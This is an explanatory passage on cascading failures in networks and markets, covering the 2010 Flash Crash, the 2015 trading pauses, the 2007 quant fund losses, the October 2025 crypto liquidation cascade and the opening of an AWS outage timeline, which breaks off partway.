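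These records can capture a leak quickly. In January 2026 one collector logged a leaked Meta route at 20:26:23, less than two minutes after the leak began and nearly 14 minutes before Cloudflare's staff started investigating. But it can take longer to get access to the records. In 2019 the RIPE query service that Levy used ran eight to twelve hours behind, although other people posted data on social media during the leak.

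Detectors have to infer what each network intended, because contracts are private and each collector covers only part of the internet. The link between CANTV and the customer whose routes it leaked was visible from only 9.9% of 1,813 observation points. *Would You Have Noticed?* (2026) tested a detector that uses RIS data on the 2025 Iberian power blackout and in a blind trial with a network's staff. The detector worked within one network but not across networks of different shapes.

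Counts of route leaks differ between sources. Radar logged eleven by CANTV alone between the start of December 2025 and early January. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет лихорадит*, reports that the security company Curator counted eleven in the whole third quarter of 2026. The two probably use different thresholds for what counts as a leak.

A collector cannot withdraw a leaked route or make other networks reject it. Only the operators of the networks that leak or accept the route can do that, and they may be asleep, unreachable or indifferent. Radar's records of CANTV's earlier leaks didn't prevent the later ones. Deliberate forgeries can last much longer. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) used public archives to reconstruct a campaign in which two networks first falsely announced themselves as the origin of Chinese carriers' addresses. From July they kept the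 real origins but forged the paths, which origin validation could not detect. The forged paths kept appearing in the archives until 14 October, nearly three months later.

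## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Feedback played a larger part in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 than in the route leak of June 2019. US share prices plunged and recovered within about 36 minutes. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled investors all day, but nothing announced that afternoon could explain such a sharp fall and rebound.

### Order books, futures and fast traders

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Anyone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest once that is used up, so a large sale can push the price down. Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb buying or selling without a large change in price.

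A futures contract fixes a price today for a deal at a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It trades only on CME, an exchange in Chicago, and in May 2010 each contract was worth about $55,000. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as insurance, because the seller makes money if the market falls.

Arbitrage normally keeps the price of E-minis close to that of the shares they track. If E-minis become cheaper, arbitrageurs buy them and sell the shares until the gap closes. High-frequency traders use fast programs to buy and sell thousands of times a day and rarely hold much for long.

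### The afternoon

The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account as a joint report in September 2010. The report took nearly five months, partly because they had no single audit trail covering all the markets. Its account of the E-mini market drew on an early version of *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), so the two are not independent evidence.

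At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. According to the staff report, the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, using methods that did consider price and time.

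High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They bought about 3,000 contracts as the price fell, and then some started selling aggressively to reduce their holdings. Many of the contracts went to other high-frequency traders, who didn't want to keep them either. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

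By 2:45:28, the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. CME's system then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Arbitrageurs who bought cheap E-minis had been selling shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which carried the selling from Chicago into the share markets. Many firms that usually stand ready to buy shares had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move, and many of those systems paused at about the same time. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but because the firms' strategies were correlated, the pauses together removed most of the buyers.

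Some sell orders could then be matched only with "stub quotes", offers to buy at absurd prices such as one cent, which firms posted because the rules required them to quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many came from ordinary customers, some of whom had left standing instructions to sell if a price fell too far. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

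### How the selling program could feed itself

Trading volume counts a contract each time it is sold. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, a program set to 9% sells 1,800 in the next. If the market trades 80,000, the program sells 7,200, even if all the extra trades came from high-frequency traders reselling the same contracts to each other. The program in effect treated high volume as demand. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,800 contracts.

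The program's sales also added to the volume that determined its next sales. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands five times within a minute, counting the first sale. The loop gain is then 0.09 × 5 = 0.45. If each contract changes hands 15 times, the gain is 0.09 × 15 = 1.35. Both counts are invented for illustration.

| Minute | Market volume, 5 trades per contract | Program's sales in the next minute | Market volume, 15 trades per contract | Program's sales in the next minute |
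|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 29,000 | 2,610 | 47,000 | 4,230 |
| 3 | 33,050 | 2,975 | 83,450 | 7,511 |
| 4 | 34,873 | 3,139 | 132,658 | 11,939 |

*Illustrative figures, not data from 6 May.*

Volume levels off at about 36,400 a minute with five trades per contract, but with 15 it keeps growing until the order is complete or something interrupts it. The gain exceeds 1 when each contract changes hands more than about 11 times. The program follows the same rule in both cases, so its safety depends on how quickly other traders resell what they buy.

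The real gain is hard to work out from the trading records. If a seller accounts for 9% of a market's trading, total volume is about 11 times its own sales, whatever the cause. So although Kirilenko and colleagues put the volume during the crash at about 14 times the size of the order, that ratio is not strong evidence of a very high gain.

### Ordinary behaviour was enough

High-frequency traders attracted much of the public blame. In the final version of *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested whether these traders had behaved differently that day. They had a record of every E-mini trade in regular hours from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's accounts, the time to the nearest second, and which side had accepted the other's offer.

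The researchers first identified intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day without building up large holdings. To qualify, a trader had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day net position had to average no more than 5% of its trading volume, and its position during the day had to stay close to that end-of-day level. The researchers classed the 16 intermediaries with the most trades as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They used only the earlier days to classify traders, so unusual behaviour on 6 May could not move a trader out of its group.

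| Group | Accounts on 6 May | How the researchers defined it |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | The most active intermediaries |
| Market makers | 179 | All other intermediaries |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | Net purchases of at least 15% of their volume |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | Net sales of at least 15% of their volume |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs |
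| Small traders | 6,880 | Fewer than ten contracts that day |

*Account numbers are from the 2014 version of the study.*

On all four days, the intermediaries' combined net holdings stayed below about 6,000 contracts. Holdings of that size were enough to cover the usual gaps between buying and selling. But during the 13 minutes of falling prices, fundamental sellers sold about 84,000 contracts more than they bought, while fundamental buyers took on only about 50,000. The gap of 34,000 was more than five times the most the intermediaries ever held. Opportunistic traders took most of it, probably because many could sell shares at the same time to offset the risk.

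The researchers then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. On the earlier days, high-frequency traders tended to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling, whereas market makers did the reverse. The high-frequency traders also reduced their holdings by about 0.5% each second. During the fall on 6 May, the researchers found a significant change in the market makers' pattern but not in the high-frequency traders'.

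An ordinary high-frequency trading tactic shows how this pattern could speed up a fall. Suppose buyers are offering to buy only 100 more contracts at an index level of 1,000.00. High-frequency traders sell them 100 contracts and immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75, the next price down. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back at 999.75 and make $1,250 in total. If it stops, they can usually buy them back at 1,000.00. The tactic makes the price reach 999.75 slightly sooner than it otherwise would.

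In the days before the crash, high-frequency traders started about 34% of all sales in which the seller accepted a buyer's offer. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step, and 15% for the first 100 after it. In a calm market, the effect of selling just before a drop lasts milliseconds and makes little difference. When selling is heavy, the same tactic uses up buyers' remaining offers faster and makes it riskier for slower market makers to keep posting new ones.

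The finding of no change is limited because the test covered only about 800 seconds, and a statistical test can miss a real change in such a short period. High-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as the price fell further. But they had always cut their holdings within minutes, so these sales need not mean that their behaviour changed. Testing these 16 traders' programs separately on an ordinary day would not have revealed the danger, which came from the programs' normal behaviour combined with an unusually large imbalance between buyers and sellers.

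### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staffs identified the fund company's order as the trigger, in a market that was already volatile and losing liquidity. The day after they published their report, CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected that the order was legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million E-mini trades. The order accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund company also sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

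The 1.3% figure is weak evidence because the company sold everything in about 20 minutes, so the rest of the day's trading could not help absorb the sale. Share of volume may also be the wrong measure. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) examined five market crashes using a theory that predicts large sales move prices much more than conventional estimates suggest. In the two that were flash crashes, prices temporarily fell even further than the theory predicted, which suggests that selling quickly made the effect worse.

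The 5% figure also follows partly from the program's design. Its target was 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so its share of current trading was below 9% when volume was growing. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, the share would be only 4.5%. The program could therefore have had a small share at the worst moment while following its rule and selling more as volume rose.

CME's third point is the strongest. The company sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and 40,000 during the recovery, so selling on that scale did not necessarily push the price down. Fundamental sellers also sold more during the recovery, about 110,000 contracts net, but fundamental buyers bought almost exactly the same number. The price recovered because buyers returned, even though the selling continued. However, the 35,000 contracts the company sold during the fall roughly equalled the 34,000 by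 which fundamental sellers' net sales had exceeded fundamental buyers' net purchases. The order is therefore hard to dismiss as a minor detail, though this doesn't prove that the market would have held up without it, since other traders would have acted differently.

Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They found suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets had broken down, so that the fund company could sell only to buyers in the E-mini market. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the first shares whose prices began to differ between exchanges were also the first to crash.

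The regulators' staffs had described arbitrage as the way the selling spread to shares. Both accounts could be right about different minutes of the crash, with arbitrage spreading the pressure at first and then failing when the futures market most needed outside buyers. They imply different remedies, however. Stronger links between markets would help if the crash worsened because the links failed. If the links spread the crash, looser ones would help, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the less integrated markets of 1929 were more resilient.

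In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. They alleged that on the day of the crash he used a program to place about $200 million of false sell orders and change them some 19,000 times, and that this contributed to the fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. His plea did not establish that he had caused the crash, and researchers who examined the order book millisecond by millisecond thought it highly unlikely that he had.

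Kirilenko and colleagues could not settle the matter, because their data covered only completed trades, and orders like Sarao's were never meant to be completed. False offers to sell can frighten away buyers, so Sarao's orders may have helped to reduce the number of buyers before the fund company's order arrived. But the dispute is mostly about what triggered the fall. Whoever started it, the intermediaries could hold only about 6,000 contracts, and fast traders' resales inflated the volume that the selling program used as its guide.

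### Why a five-second pause worked

CME's safeguard is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. CME designed it for falls in which one automatic sell order sets off the next. It was triggered if such a chain would have moved the E-mini outside an allowed range of six index points, about half a percent, in either direction.

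During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades could take place. High-frequency traders had to stop passing contracts to one another, and buy orders could accumulate because sellers could no longer fill each one as soon as it appeared. CME then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. The auction matched the waiting orders at a single price instead of rewarding whoever acted first.

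The five-second pause was long enough for programs to respond, though probably too short for most people to reassess the market. It gave traders who already wanted E-minis at the lower price time to post their bids, so buyers had a chance to catch up with sellers. The pause didn't stop the fund company's program, which went on to sell more than half of its order.

The price steadied within seconds of trading reopening, after falling for 13 minutes. Shares, which trade on many exchanges and had no comparable pause for individual companies, went on falling. US share markets did have a market-wide circuit breaker, but the fall was too small to trigger it. A single episode can't show what would have happened without the pause, and the price had already fallen far enough to attract buyers, so it might have stopped falling anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that exchanges should make more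 use of short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening.

### 24 August 2015: when too many pauses got in the way

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges and regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, and later a more elaborate system called limit up-limit down, which the SEC approved as a trial in 2012. This system sets a moving range of permitted prices for each share or fund and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of that range.

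The system came under severe strain on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. Financial Advisor reported more than 1,000 trading pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose units trade like shares. SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar cited an estimate that these made up about 85% of the day's pauses, Markets Media reported. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

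Arbitrage normally prevents such gaps. If a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell the shares. To do this, they need current prices for the shares and a market to sell them in. That morning, many shares had opened late or were themselves paused.

Suppose a unit of a fund was last worth $100, and trading has stopped in companies that make up a fifth of its holdings. If their shares could reopen anywhere from 20% below their last price to that price, the unit could be worth anything from $96 to $100. A cautious arbitrageur offers $96 or less, or makes no offer until the shares reopen. The fund's price may then fall far enough to trigger a pause in trading of the fund itself, and the fund may reopen with just as few buyers.

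Each pause protected investors in one share or fund, but it could also make related funds harder to value. The circuit breakers may therefore have contributed to a feedback loop in which pauses made prices uncertain, uncertain prices reduced the number of buyers, and having fewer buyers led to more pauses. In August 2015 hundreds of related securities stopped and restarted at different times, whereas in May 2010 CME had paused a single contract that traded nowhere else and reopened it for everyone at once.

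It is unclear how much of the disruption this loop caused. In its analysis, the SEC also blamed orders to sell at whatever price was available, and The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC criticised how exchanges opened trading that morning. The market was also falling for other reasons, so some pauses probably worked as intended.

### How the rules changed

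Later changes dealt mainly with how trading starts and restarts. If a share opens without a trade, its permitted price range now starts from the previous day's closing price, not from the offers in the order book. Under an amendment approved in January 2017, a pause lasts until the share's main exchange has held a reopening auction, so other exchanges can't restart trading first. The main exchanges also agreed to extend a pause if buyers and sellers remain too far apart. The SEC made limit up-limit down permanent in April 2019.

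The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current rules. The system averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets limits around that average. For shares worth more than $3, the limits are 5% either way for large companies and many funds, and 10% for most others. The limits for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. A large company's share averaging $25 can therefore usually trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

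If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, or the highest offer to buy rises to $26.25, the share enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to accept or cancel the offers at the limit. If they don't, trading pauses for five minutes.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses. According to the committee, 11.1% of limit states turned into pauses, so about 89% cleared within 15 seconds. A single trader's badly priced offer in a quiet share can cause a limit state, so these figures don't mean that the rule prevented tens of thousands of crashes. About 65% of pauses were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more. Among the roughly 1,000 large companies, there was less than one pause a day on average.

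On 24 August 2015, the funds alone had more than 20 times the average of 43 pauses a day for all securities. The annual number of pauses rose by 22.5% from 2024, but the committee saw no need to adjust the limits.

A separate circuit breaker still covers the whole market. On four days in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 fell 7%. A market-wide pause avoids one of the problems of August 2015 because related shares and funds all stop trading together.

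Major US exchanges planned to begin overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Fewer people trade at night, so liquidity is lower. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) set temporary price limits that stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20% below the day's closing price or the last sale by 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $50 and last sold for $48 could trade between $38.40 and $60.

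Trading doesn't pause automatically when a share reaches an overnight limit. The share's main exchange can stop trading if the limits are preventing a fair price, but the share then stays closed until the overnight session ends. The SEC reasoned that more people were likely to be trading by then. This fits what happened in 2010, when a very short pause helped because buyers were available to respond. At three in the morning there may be too few buyers for a five-minute pause to have the same effect. The exchanges will study the first months of overnight trading before they propose permanent rules.

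## Forced selling by traders with the same rules: August 2007 and October 2025

The fund company in May 2010 chose when to sell and how fast. Traders who use borrowed money may not have that choice, because a loss can force them to sell immediately, whatever the price. Many traders appear to have been forced to sell at the same time in August 2007, and many certainly were in October 2025.

### How a loss turns into a sale

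Leverage means using borrowed money to hold more assets than one could otherwise afford. A fund that holds shares worth 100, bought with 10 of its investors' money and 90 of debt, has leverage of 10 to 1. The 10 is the fund's equity, the part that would remain after it repaid the loan. Lenders require a minimum amount of equity, called margin, to protect themselves if prices fall. If the fund's equity drops below that minimum, it must put in more money or sell assets to repay part of the loan.

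Suppose the fund has to keep its leverage at 10 to 1, and share prices fall by 2%.

| | Assets | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| After the 2% fall | 98 | 90 | 8 | 12.25 to 1 |
| After selling 18 to repay debt | 80 | 72 | 8 | 10 to 1 |

The fund lost 2 but has to sell 18. In general, the required sale is the loss multiplied by one less than the leverage, so here it is 2 × 9 = 18. At 5 to 1, the same fall would require sales of 8.

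One fund's sales can cause losses at another. Suppose the first fund lost its 2 on mortgages and sold shares because they were easier to sell. If those sales push share prices down by 1%, a second fund with 100 of the same shares and 10 of equity loses 1 and must sell 9, even though it never owned a mortgage. Its sales push prices down again. If every holder has leverage of 10 to 1, the gain of this loop exceeds 1 whenever selling 1% of their holdings lowers the price by more than about 0.11%.

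### August 2007: losses in a calm market

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to pick shares suffered unprecedented losses. The following week, the press reported that these funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

Many of these funds were "market-neutral". They bought shares their models ranked highly and sold short an equal value of shares their models ranked poorly. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the whole market falls, the gain on the short positions offsets the loss on the shares the fund owns.

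This protection fails when another fund with the same positions closes them quickly. That fund sells the shares that both own and buys back the shares that both have sold short. The fund that keeps its positions then loses money on both the shares it owns and the shares it has sold short, even if the market as a whole hardly moves.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see what any fund held, so they simulated a simple strategy to infer what funds were doing. Each day it bought the previous day's losers and shorted the previous day's winners, in proportion to how far each share's return was from the average. For example, if the average share had risen 1%, it bought a share that had fallen 1% and shorted an equal amount of one that had risen 3%. The strategy makes money when such moves partly reverse, as they often do. It loses money when prices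 keep moving the same way, as they tend to while a large fund is closing its positions.

The strategy had become much less profitable as more capital went into the same trades. Before trading costs, its average daily return across US shares fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. A fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to 1 in 2006 to match its 1998 returns, so Khandani and Lo also simulated August 2007 at that level. They count both long and short positions, so a fund at 8 to 1 uses $25 million of capital to own $100 million of shares and short another $100 million.

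| August 2007 | Return at the basic 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week, including Monday | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The week was unremarkable only for a fund that kept its positions through Friday. A fund leveraged 8 to 1 that did so had lost 3.7% of its Monday-evening capital by Friday evening, while one that halved its positions on Thursday evening had lost about 15.6%. Keeping the positions also required a lender willing to accept more leverage, because three days of losses would have raised the fund's leverage to about 11 to 1.

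Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had rapidly closed a similar portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Its trades hurt funds with similar holdings, which then cut their own positions and deepened the losses. The broad market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall can't explain the funds' losses on those days. The losses were heaviest in certain groups of mostly medium-sized companies, which probably suited these funds best, since the largest companies offered too little profit and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk. Friday's rebound also suggests hurried selling, because the effect of bad news about the companies would have lasted longer.

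All of this evidence is indirect. Funds keep their holdings secret, and Khandani and Lo had no access to the records of the funds or their lenders. They could not tell whether a lender had forced the first sales or several managers had separately decided to reduce risk, without realising how many others held the same shares.

In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to run simulations, which pointed to a brief burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August, a day before the probe first showed losses. They also concluded that some of the money normally available to buy from sellers was no longer in the market from 8 August. Part of the later damage may therefore have come from a lack of buyers, as in 2010.

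The funds could end up with similar portfolios without copying one another, because they built their models on the same price history and found the same patterns in it. Many also used the same few commercial programs to measure risk. Khandani and Lo also describe how the strategies made their own risk harder to see. Buying losers and selling winners smooths price movements, so past prices looked steady, and managers took this as a reason to borrow more.

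Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, a move that large should practically never happen. A more likely explanation than chance is that the risk models did not account for many funds trading the same shares in the same direction.

### October 2025: selling by software

In 2007 managers and lenders had days to decide what to sell, but on crypto exchanges software decides within seconds. Most trading there is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader with a long position gains if the price rises, and one with a short position gains if it falls. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 to 1, compared with roughly 10 or 15 to 1 for share-index futures in Chicago.

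Each trader deposits margin with the exchange, and a program called a liquidation engine closes any position whose margin runs low. In an example from Chitra, a trader puts up $1,000 to hold a long position worth $10,000. When the price has fallen 9%, the trader has lost $900 and the engine sells. If it sells at no more than 10% below the starting price, the margin covers the loss. If the price has dropped 12% by the time it sells, the loss is $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

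The trigger in October 2025 was political. In *The Great De-Leveraging*, Ved traces the first anxiety to Thursday 9 October, when China tightened its export controls on rare earths. On Friday President Trump threatened to retaliate, and hours later he announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports. Forced sales then lowered prices, which used up other traders' margin and forced them to sell too.

| Friday 10 October (UTC) | Event |
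|---|---|
| About 15:00 | Trump criticises China's controls and threatens to retaliate |
| 20:50 | The heaviest half hour of forced Bitcoin sales begins on the exchange Hyperliquid |
| 21:18 | Binance's system for moving money between accounts slows down, until 21:51 |
| 21:19 | Forced Bitcoin sales on Hyperliquid peak at $641 million in one minute |
| 21:36 | Binance's reference prices for three tokens become unreliable, until 22:15 |

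Hyperliquid records its trades on a public ledger, so its feedback can be measured. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) used this record to estimate how much further selling each forced sale of Bitcoin contracts caused. In the half hour from 20:50, every $100 million of forced sales in the order book lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size triggered about $20 million more forced sales. R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, was therefore about 0.2, counting each dollar of forced selling as a failure. R was lower before and after that half hour.

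The chain reaction was surprisingly weak for the largest event of its kind. About 88% of the forced sales that reached Hyperliquid's order book after 20:50 came in that first half hour. The pattern looks more like one shock forcing many sales at once than like each forced sale causing the next.

But the estimate covers only Hyperliquid. A lower price there could force sales on Binance, which could lower the price on Hyperliquid again. As with the two companies that set off failures in each other, a low figure for one exchange doesn't rule out a runaway cascade across the market. Hyperliquid also has a backstop that takes over failing positions without selling them in the order book. It absorbed 63% of forced Bitcoin sales after 20:50, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Without the backstop, R would presumably have been higher.

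### When the margin itself lost value

Binance had also relied too heavily on its own order books to value three tokens that its traders could use as margin, according to MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026), a summary of Binance's own review. The tokens were USDe, which is meant to be worth one dollar, and WBETH and BNSOL, which represent holdings of the coins ether and solana. Traders who used these tokens as margin therefore all depended on prices in one market.

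As buyers disappeared, USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance, and WBETH and BNSOL each fell by 80% within minutes, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. A trader's margin of 1,000 USDe was then worth only about $650, even if the price of the coin they were betting on had not moved. Forced sales of the tokens then pushed their prices down further. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* concludes that Binance closed positions that could have survived if it had used prices from several exchanges.

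A rival exchange's chief executive blamed Binance for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe. According to AMBCrypto, Binance accepts that the faulty prices contributed to some forced sales but denies that they caused the crash. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* puts the market's low at 21:20 to 21:21, before the tokens lost their value. A later Binance review put about 75% of the day's forced sales before that point.

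Binance has an obvious interest in this account of the timing, but Hyperliquid's records fit it, since most of the forced Bitcoin sales there were over by 21:20. The token prices probably worsened a crash already under way. The slow transfer system may have added to the harm by making it harder for traders to top up their margin.

Only days earlier, Binance had announced a better method. It planned to value WBETH and BNSOL by the coins that back them, according to 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that the exchange later paid about $283 million to users harmed by the collapse of the three tokens.

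### Closing the winners' positions

Each long position in a futures market has a matching short one, so the winners' profits come from the losers. If the losers can't pay and the exchange's reserves run out, the exchange closes some winning positions early to cover the gap, a last resort called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges rank the winners by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and close the highest-scoring positions first. A trader with a 20% profit at 10 to 1 leverage scores 200 and loses their position before one with a 50% profit at 2 to 1, who scores 100.

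Chitra found that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Hyperliquid's founder said the exchange had no unpaid debts and had stayed online throughout, according to bitbank's *Hyperliquidの創設者、今回の市場変動で不良債権が発生しなかったと発表*. Chitra's analysis doesn't contradict this, but suggests Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more profit from the winning traders than it needed to cover the gap. Chitra also proved that no auto-deleveraging rule can fully secure an exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fair treatment of traders all at once.

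Auto-deleveraging can also create new sellers. Suppose a firm owns $100 of a coin and has a $100 short position to protect itself. If the price falls 20%, the loss on the coin and the gain on the short cancel out. If the exchange then closes the short, the firm keeps its $20 gain, but its remaining $80 of the coin is no longer protected, so it has a reason to sell.

The firms most exposed to this are often market makers, and a falling market needs their offers to buy. Jaupi writes in *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* that BitMEX, the exchange that introduced the ranking formula, called the resulting "ADL Feedback Loop" the defining failure of the crash in a report. The loop is plausible, but it is uncertain how much of the price fall it caused.

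### How large the liquidations were

The usual estimate for October 2025 is that $19 billion of positions were liquidated across about 1.6 million accounts. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) also cites this figure. BitMEX put the total at about $20 billion. Galaxy counted just over $17 billion, including $10.08 billion on Hyperliquid, $4.58 billion on Bybit and $2.31 billion on Binance.

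Binance's share looks low, given that it accounts for about 39% of the direct buying and selling of coins on centralised exchanges, according to *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026). Binance has also stopped publishing detailed records of individual liquidations, as Garcia Seuma points out, so the true total could be higher.

Published breakdowns are not always consistent either. CoinGecko gives a total of over $19 billion and attributes about 70% of it, or $6.93 billion, to a single 40-minute period. But $6.93 billion is 70% of only about $9.9 billion.

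These figures measure the size of the positions, not the money people lost. In Chitra's example, closing the position adds about $10,000 to the total, though the trader put up only $1,000. Payment Expert (2026) nevertheless reported the $19 billion as "direct losses". On Hyperliquid, where liquidations came to $10.08 billion, traders lost about $1.23 billion, according to Cryptonewz (2025).

### Hidden positions and published rules

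The fund managers of 2007 did not know how many others held the same shares. That kind of ignorance can't explain October 2025, because traders' open positions on Hyperliquid were public. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes how Hyperliquid also publishes its rules for liquidation and auto-deleveraging and carries them out on a ledger that anyone can read. It did not publish the program itself, which the security firm OtterSec had to reverse-engineer.

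Publishing the rules did not change the incentives. A trader who can see that a 10% fall will force others to sell can sell early or bet on the fall, but can't make the others borrow less.

Garcia Seuma used public data to test whether the amount of leverage, the thinness of the order book or a combination of the two had predicted how severe a crash would be, and found that none of them did. A detailed map of the prices at which positions would close might predict severity better, but that remains untested.

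### What would have helped, and what it would have cost

Greater differences between funds' holdings would probably have helped in 2007, because one fund's sales hurt another only where their holdings overlap. Each fund typically held several hundred different shares, but that was not enough. To make their holdings differ more from other funds', managers would have had to give up trades that their data favoured, without knowing which ones were crowded.

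Holding a variety of assets offers less protection in crypto. Garcia Seuma studied seven crashes between 2022 and 2025 using panels of 22 to 30 coins. In six of them, including October 2025, the coins began to move almost in step, with an average correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90, so a trader who had spread money across ten coins would have seen them all fall together.

Slower liquidation gives buyers time to arrive, as they did by the Friday in 2007, but the lender or exchange carries the risk while it waits. In Chitra's example, the trader still has $100 of margin after the price falls 9%, but the exchange is $200 short once the fall reaches 12%. Waiting helps only if the price recovers, which nobody can know at the time. A backstop like Hyperliquid's also keeps forced sales out of the order book, but someone has to bear the loss if prices keep falling. Garcia Seuma predicts stronger feedback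 on exchanges without a backstop, which researchers could test if those exchanges released their records.

Larger margins have the most direct effect because they reduce the loop gain. Lowering leverage from 10:1 to 5:1 cuts the sales that follow a given price fall by more than half. It also roughly halves a fund's profit in good years, before the cost of borrowing, and leaves the fund less money to buy from other sellers on ordinary days. Khandani and Lo doubted that funds would accept this voluntarily. If all the funds agreed to borrow less, each could beat its competitors by breaking the agreement, so a lender or regulator would probably have to impose the limit.

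The limit also has to be in place before trouble starts. If a lender responds to a crisis by cutting the maximum leverage from 10 to 1 to 5 to 1, a fund with assets of 100 and equity of 10 must sell half its assets, even if their price has not yet fallen.

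## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations, began on 19 October 2025, nine days after the crypto crash, and lasted fourteen and a half hours. Engineers repaired the original fault in under three hours, but it had caused overloads and backlogs that took almost twelve more hours to clear. The failure affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *Outage Analysis* (2025).

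The fault was in DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB to store their own records. Most of the times below come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). They are in Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
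| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers trace the problem to that record |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record, but AWS still can't launch new virtual machines |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the overloaded system |
| 5:28 a.m. | Launches begin to succeed, but network updates pile up |
| 5:30 a.m. | Some load balancers start refusing connections |
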